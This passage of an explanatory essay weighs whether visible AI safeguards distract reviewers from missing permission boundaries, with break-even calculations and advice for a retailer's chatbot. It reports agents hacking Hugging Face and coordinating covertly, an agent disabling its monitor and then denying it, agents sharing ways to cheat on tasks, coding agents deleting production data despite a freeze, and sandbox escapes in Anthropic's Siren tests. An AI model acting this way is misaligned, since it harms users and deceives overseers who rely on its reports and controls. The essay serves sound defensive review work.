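| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the agents' activity | They stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. But in June, at least, the security tool worked, responders found the cause of the alert, and staff decided that the test could continue. Like Target's security team, they received a warning, so a reassuring safeguard can't have hidden it, though it may have made the warning seem less urgent.

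The July repair is more likely to have suppressed scrutiny. Responders fixed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed before the company understood what the agents had been doing. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, which was an obvious sign that the agents were working together. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the start of the main attack to 8 July, the day after testing resumed. The repair resembles the retailer adding a phrase to its list after a red team gets past the filter.

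OpenAI relied on the repair when it restarted the tests, but there is no direct evidence that the repair made anyone stop asking questions. One team had seen the message board in May and responders had come across it in June, yet the leaders in charge in July didn't know about it. A failure to pass on information therefore explains much of the neglect. OpenAI seems to see the problem similarly, since it has promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can approve a restart.

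Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on its assessment of the model's intent at the start of the test and should have reassessed it as the agents gained new abilities (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). Alabi said this a month before the technical report came out, so it was an outsider's inference. Staff's June decision to let the test continue fits his view fairly well, because the agents kept using their administrator access for another week.

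Of these incidents, the July repair comes closest to showing suppressed scrutiny. OpenAI is still reviewing how it responded to the early signs. The outside investigation can't provide that information because its terms excluded the safeguards.

### Failures in ordinary products

Most companies don't run hacking tests on unreleased models, and failures in everyday products are often closer to the retailer's case. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted his production database, along with records on more than 1,200 executives.

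The visible safeguard was an instruction, but nothing separated the data the agent could experiment with from the data the business depended on. Lemkin, who was a customer and not a reviewer, relied on the instruction to some extent, since he kept using the agent while it could reach the live database. But he had already complained that the agent made unauthorised changes, and he said afterwards that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze.

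Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible and announced the company would automatically separate development and production databases. Replit hasn't publicly explained why it launched the agent without that separation. Its developers may have trusted instructions too much, or they may not have built the feature yet. The case is consistent with the idea that visible safeguards reduced scrutiny of missing ones, but it is weak evidence for it.

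In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service the previous December. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon denied that AI was to blame, saying that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

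This is very similar to the retailer's situation, with a confirmation step that everyone could see and permissions that were too broad. This case too is compatible with the fear that the visible step made the permissions seem less important, but does not confirm it. Amazon has published nothing to suggest that anyone reasoned this way, and companies gave engineers overly broad permissions long before they had AI agents.

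A hiring chatbot used by McDonald's provides some evidence that a working safeguard doesn't always stop people from looking for gaps elsewhere. In 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tested the chatbot, made by Paradox.ai, for prompt injection and found no weakness. They kept looking and found an old test account with an extremely weak password, which could have given them access to up to 64 million records about job applicants.

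Carroll and Curry were curious volunteers who chose what to examine, so they had none of the constraints of a paid audit. Paradox.ai said that nobody had logged in to the account since 2019 and that it should have been shut down. The company seems to have forgotten the account, and there is no sign that it stayed open because of confidence in the chatbot.

In January 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products. The first lesson is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it, and the team recommends starting with the possible harm instead of a particular method of attack. It also warns that AI products still have ordinary security flaws. For example, the team found a vulnerability in an outdated software component of a video-processing application, which testing the model's refusals would not have revealed.

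These lessons show that skilled reviewers can look beyond the most visible safeguards, and that they think others need reminding to do so. But Microsoft's team didn't compare products with and without filters, or report what earlier reviewers had examined, so its advice isn't evidence of how often a filter causes someone to miss a gap.

### Which incidents become public

We know about all of these cases only because people noticed them and chose to publish them. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* describes one that might easily have stayed hidden. In August 2026, two outside researchers searching the web found more than 15,000 edits on a German programming wiki, which they traced to OpenAI agents sharing ways to cheat on tasks. The evidence for the link was circumstantial, but Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks and hadn't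 disclosed it.

The article also overlooks OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July when it claims that automated monitoring had never detected a breakout at OpenAI or Anthropic. But it is right that companies have a lot of control over which incidents outsiders can study. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically.

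Companies also decide how much to reveal about their own staff. Anthropic describes its approach as a "blameless postmortem culture", a common engineering practice that makes staff more likely to admit mistakes because they don't expect punishment. But a blameless public account may contain little about what particular people believed, which investigators need to know to answer the question about reliance. Investigators also can't always trust what an agent reports. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that removed a monitor from a program and then denied it.

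Even a complete list of incidents would be hard to interpret, because visible safeguards are so common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 deployments have an overly broad credential, and 800 of them have a filter. If reviewers find the credential in 60% of deployments whether or not there is a filter, they miss it in 320 deployments with a filter and 80 without. If each of those 400 deployments is equally likely to leak, 80% of the leaks will happen in deployments with a filter, even though the filters didn't make reviewers any less likely to find the credential.

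Suppose instead that the filter does distract reviewers, so that they find only 50% of the credentials when a filter is visible. They leave 400 exposed deployments with a filter and 80 without, and the share of leaks from deployments with a filter rises to 83%. That difference of three percentage points would be very hard to detect in a few dozen published incidents. Researchers would also need data on deployments where reviewers saw the filter and still found the credential in time, but companies rarely publish reports when nothing has gone wrong.

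## When is a weak safeguard worth keeping, and how can reviewers find the gap?

The retailer can't learn from published incidents whether its keyword filter distracts reviewers, but it still has to decide whether to keep the filter. It can calculate how much harm the filter must prevent to offset a given amount of distraction. It can also change how reviewers examine the agent so that the filter is less likely to distract them.

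### The break-even point

Take only deployments that lack a boundary they need. Let *q* be the chance that a review finds the gap when no filter is on show, and *r* the chance when there is one. Let *f* be the share of the harm that the filter stops where the gap remains. If companies repair every gap that reviewers find, the remaining harm is proportional to 1 − *q* without a filter and to (1 − *r*) × (1 − *f*) with one. The filter therefore reduces harm when

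(1 − *r*) × (1 − *f*) < 1 − *q*

which rearranges to

*f* > (*q* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Suppose reviewers find the retailer's broad credential 60% of the time without the filter and 40% of the time with it. Of 100 such deployments, 40 would stay exposed without the filter and 60 with it. To leave customers better off, the filter would have to stop more than a third of the harm in those 60. The table shows how this threshold changes with other invented numbers.

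| Reviews that find the gap, no filter | Reviews that find the gap, filter on show | Share of harm the filter must stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 18% | More than 2.4% |
| 30% | 10% | More than 22% |
| 60% | 40% | More than 33% |
| 90% | 70% | More than 67% |
| 60% | 60% | Any at all |

If a visible filter lowers the share of gaps that reviewers find by 20 percentage points, it does the most damage where reviewers are good. If they would have found 90 of 100 gaps, the distraction triples the number of exposed deployments from 10 to 30. If they would have found only 20, it raises the number by a quarter, from 80 to 100, and even a weak filter is worth having.

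The formula leaves out the honest customers a filter turns away and the filter's value as a backup in deployments whose boundary fails later. Since nobody has measured *q* and *r* for AI reviews, the retailer can't look up the answer. But if it arranges its reviews so that *r* equals *q*, any filter that works at all helps, so it doesn't need to know either number.

### Accidents and persistent attackers

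The value of *f* depends on who is making the attempts. Suppose a filter has a 90% chance of blocking each attempt, independently of the others. It stops 90% of one-off accidents, such as a customer's careless question. If someone tries 20 times, the chance that it blocks every attempt is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

The next table covers the case where one successful attempt does all the harm. It uses the example in which 40 of 100 deployments stay exposed without a filter and 60 stay exposed with one.

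| Attempts per attacker | Chance that the filter stops them all | Remaining harm, with the filter | Remaining harm, no filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 6 | 40 |
| 5 | 59% | 25 | 40 |
| 10 | 35% | 39 | 40 |
| 11 | 31% | 41 | 40 |
| 20 | 12% | 53 | 40 |

The same filter can work extremely well against accidents and still be worse than having no filter against anyone who tries more than ten times. Most companies face both accidents and persistent attackers. If a company faces only single accidents and attackers who try 20 times, the filter is worth having as long as accidents would cause more than about 27% of the harm.

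The retailer could also make a simple change to its login system. If the system locked an account after five blocked messages, the filter would stop 59% of these attackers instead of 12%. Improving the filter to block 95% of attempts would raise that share only to 36%. However, an attacker can open new accounts, and one who knows the filter's blind spot needs only one try.

### List what the agent can reach before looking at its safeguards

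The most direct way to make *r* equal *q* is to hide the filter until the reviewer has finished searching. The reviewer learns what the agent is for, gets access to its permissions, and lists everything the agent can read, change or send before opening the filter's settings page.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. A filter's success rate doesn't measure this increase in potential damage. Reviewers can see it in a list of permissions, which is another reason to start there.

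Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar order in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They advise outside reviewers to work out for themselves how a system could cause harm and how serious the harm would be, and then compare the result with the developer's analysis. Each team member should do this alone before the group discusses it, so that nobody's first idea steers the rest. The advice draws on their experience with a single team, which began by reading the developer's paper, so they could not compare the two approaches.

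The method depends on how much access reviewers have. Google DeepMind's paper didn't make clear whether "the model" included its tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, so the reviewers had to build their own picture of the system. Some developers now let outsiders see much more. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, and thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic also gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate its hacking incidents, with an option to extend.

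The retailer's reviewer needs far less, only a read-only view of the permissions page. The harder problem is that the retailer's own staff already know about the filter, so someone from another team could make the list instead. That person should also record the broad credential as a finding before anyone mentions the filter. A manager who trusts the filter may still delay the repair, and in the formula an unrepaired gap counts the same as an undiscovered one.

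### Test with the filters off, behind a boundary that works

When a tester asks the retailer's agent for the addresses of "other customers", the filter refuses the request and the tester learns nothing about the database. With the filter off, the same request returns the addresses.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. The evaluation has 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, and the models ran without the safeguards that released products have, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026). The newest models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. In 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading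 of the task allowed, compared with 25.8% for the older Claude Mythos 5. If classifiers had blocked some of these actions, it would have been harder to see how the models themselves tend to act.

Siren measures models, though, and nobody seems to have tested whether human reviewers find more missing boundaries when the filters are off. Switching them off is also dangerous if a boundary turns out to be missing, as it was in Anthropic's hacking tests. Siren's faulty sandboxes therefore run inside a hardened one. The retailer could test a copy of its system with invented customers and the filter off, then repeat the tests with the filter on, as it will be for real customers.

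Before each run, someone should check that the remaining boundary holds. Anthropic now asks this of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards, and follows the same rules itself. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. The model examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise this test closely, and it runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for a solution elsewhere.

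There is some evidence that sandboxes contain faults for such checks to find. When Anthropic scanned transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. But the scan came after the runs, and Anthropic hasn't reported how many faults its advance checks catch. Introducing the new measures meant pausing outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, the company's own tests. Some high-risk training was still on hold at the end of August.

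An ordinary company can do a simpler version almost for free. Every day, a script could log in as a test customer, request another test customer's record from the database, and raise an alarm if the request succeeds. A permission that goes wrong at a random time stays wrong, on average, for half the interval between checks, which is six months with an annual audit and half a day with a daily script. The script tests only the route it uses, so it can't replace the list of everything the agent can reach.

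### Write limits as instructions, not as claims

Anthropic also advises testers to tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas the claim about access becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat whatever it reaches as part of a simulation.

There is good evidence that clear instructions help. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when it had just read the reminder, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, and in 40% after three turns. Without the reminder, it never stopped. On a task that runs for hours, a single sentence at the start may therefore have little effect.

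In the Siren tests, Faisal reports, naming the type of sandbox and listing six explicit rules also made models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. One rule told them to stop and say so if the task needed something they hadn't been given. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Providing a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox cut it by 7 to 33 points.

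Models seem to behave better when they have an acceptable way to stop. In replays of another incident, Anthropic told its research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Each time, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target.

Anthropic's advice on wording is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments compared an instruction with a claim. In Siren, the successful prompt contained both a description of the sandbox and a set of rules. A direct test would leave the same connection open and change only one sentence, from an instruction to a claim.

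Faisal draws a stronger lesson from Siren, that clear rules do more than any barrier. The experiment can't support this, because every barrier in it was deliberately faulty. 杨 (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, that Anthropic stressed that such measures don't replace configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

The same advice could improve documents that people read. The risk register could replace its claim "mitigated by message filter" with the instruction "Confirm that the agent can't read another customer's record," which tells the reviewer to check the database regardless of what the last reviewer believed. The closest evidence is from Liu and Gao, whose AI code reviewers found more flaws when they had to verify each assurance in a separate step, but nobody seems to have tested this with human reviewers.

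### State what each safeguard covers, and what nothing covers

OpenAI's instructions for its misalignment monitor are a good example of how to describe a safeguard, because developers who read them know what else to check. The instructions list which requests the monitor covers. They also warn that an alert doesn't prove the agent did anything wrong, that a record marking a request as paused doesn't confirm the agent stopped, and that the alerts aren't a complete audit history.

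Some limits show up only in testing. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. This supports Anthropic's advice that monitors should also watch network activity, which doesn't depend on what the model believes.

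Even a candid list of safeguards leaves out the places that have none. It is better to list the agent's actions and then write down which safeguards, if any, cover each one.

| What the retailer's agent does | What protects it | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads customers' messages | Keyword filter | Any request that avoids the listed phrases |
| Writes replies | Disclaimer, gift-card monitor | Addresses; card numbers in groups of four |
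| Looks up records | Nothing | Every customer's record |
| Changes delivery addresses | Nothing | Every customer's address |

The news-headline experiment gives this some indirect support, because labels on verified headlines made people less willing to share unmarked false ones. The main burden is keeping the table up to date. If the retailer lets the agent issue refunds and nobody adds a row for refunds, the table itself will give false assurance. The table would also help an attacker, so the full version should stay inside the company.

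The person who writes the table can forget a row, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that readers won't compensate for the omission. Adding "database permissions" to an audit form is therefore likely to work better than reminding reviewers to think about "other controls".

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suggest questions that a review form about filters and outputs would miss: whether permissions hold up under attack, whether the system stays safe as it stores memories and receives updates, and whether the organisation can still step in. The form also needs to cover combinations of risks. Barrett and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's safety framework assessed misuse and misalignment separately, which left out a person misusing a misaligned model.

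If the reviewer has only an hour, each new heading leaves less time for the others. No list will ever be complete, either. Anthropic warns that more capable models are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around "restrictions nobody thought to write down".

### Argue that the system is unsafe

Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind said a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least a basic awareness of its situation to cause such harm. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini didn't meet both conditions.

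Barrett and colleagues approached this by trying to show that the system was not safe. They began with the premise about stealth and looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the ordinary controls failed to stop a single change that had privileged access.

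These accidents are relevant to DeepMind's argument, even though it was about deliberate harm. If a careless change can pass the ordinary checks, a malicious one might too, without exceptional stealth. The retailer's credential is dangerous for much the same reason.

The team then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify using the system. In the first, the team argued that DeepMind's tests showed how Gemini behaved on certain tasks, whereas the claim in the safety case was that Gemini lacked an ability altogether. In the second, the team criticised the reliance on human oversight, which the paper hadn't described in practical terms and which might not keep pace with an AI system. In the third, the team argued that testing a product isn't enough without evidence about how the organisation builds and runs it. The team judged that the tests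 moderately supported narrow claims about the tasks and only weakly supported claims about real use.

All this took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work. That is a lot for a shop's chatbot, but reviewers can do a small version in an hour by supposing that Daniel's address has leaked even though the filter worked perfectly, and asking how it happened.

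It is hard to say how much of the team's success came from the method, because there was only one review and four months of any careful reading might have turned up many of the same problems. Barrett and colleagues also judged the paper by the standards for a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether DeepMind had used the paper to make one.

Shahriar and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test. AI reviewers caught more flaws, but also raised more false alarms, when asked to look for violations than when asked to verify compliance. A human reviewer who sets out to prove a system unsafe will probably do the same, and somebody has to spend time ruling out the false alarms.

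### Plant gaps and rehearse the response

Kasneci and Kasneci also worry about "fictional human oversight", in which a person officially reviews an AI system but lacks the time, evidence or authority to judge it independently. If that person approves nearly everything, the system may be very good or the review may be a formality. They suggest planting errors and measuring how many the reviewer detects to tell which is true. This is a proposal rather than a result, since their paper is a perspective article.

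The retailer could plant its broad credential in copies of the agent and count how many reviewers report it. That would give a rough value for *r*, or for *q* if it hid the filter. But if reviewers found 12 of 20 planted gaps, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. One company can learn that its reviewers are very bad at finding gaps, but it can't run enough reviews to learn whether the filter makes them a little worse.

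Reviewers can also use planted gaps to estimate roughly how many real ones remain. Suppose they find 60% of the planted gaps and three real ones. If real gaps are equally hard to find, there were probably about five, so about two remain. This estimate is likely to be too low, because people plant the kinds of gaps they can already imagine. Someone also has to keep the planted gaps away from real customers' data and remove them afterwards.

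Finding a problem doesn't help if the person who finds it can't act on it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists four things an overseer needs, drawn from earlier research: enough knowledge of the system, the power to change what it does, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. An overseer with full authority may still fail if they are tired or being threatened.

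Ditz and colleagues also treat oversight as something an attacker might target. They map how information passes between users, the AI, the overseer and managers, then look for places where an attacker could impersonate someone, alter a message or block it. At the retailer, for example, an attacker could get the agent to repeat made-up sixteen-digit numbers until false gift-card alerts filled the security team's inbox.

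A drill would test several of these requirements together. The retailer could send a realistic alert at night and time how long the person on duty takes to revoke the agent's credential. The retailer might find that only a manager can revoke it, or that nobody on the night shift knows which credential the agent uses. The drill would interrupt the chat service for a few minutes. Like the planted errors, the drill is a sensible idea, but nobody seems to have tested it on AI deployments.

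### The whole sequence at the retailer

The order of the steps matters in two places. The reviewer has to list the agent's permissions before seeing the filter, and the retailer has to secure its test copy before anyone switches the filter off.

| Step at the retailer | Tested, or only advised? |
| --- | --- |
| A reviewer who hasn't seen the filter lists what the credential can read and change, and records that it is too broad | Advised |
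| In a sealed copy with the filter off, a test customer asks for another's address and gets it | Used to test AI models; not tested as a way to help reviewers |
| The reviewer sees the safeguards and fills in the table of what protects each action | Advised, with indirect support from headline labels |
| The reviewer adds missing causes and argues that Daniel's data could still leak | Partly tested, on people judging fault trees and AI models reading code |
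| The retailer narrows the credential, and a daily script attempts a forbidden lookup | The boundary is testable each day; the effect of the routine on safety is unmeasured |
| The agent's instructions limit it to the logged-in customer's orders and tell it to report any wider access | Tested on AI models, but not against a claim that it has no such access |
| The retailer plants gaps in later reviews and runs a night-time drill | Advised |

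For a small company, the permissions list and the daily script are the best place to start. Together they might take a day to set up, and they deal directly with the credential. The planted gaps make more sense for a firm that reviews dozens of agents a year.

The retailer may not be able to narrow the credential right away, since it first has to build another way for customers to change their addresses. It should keep the filter in the meantime, because the filter still stops some leaks and can no longer distract anyone from the gap, which the reviewer has already found. Once the narrower credential is in place and the script is running, the filter will have much less to do. The retailer could then drop "other customers" from the filter's list and stop turning away people who only want to know whether the kettle is noisy.
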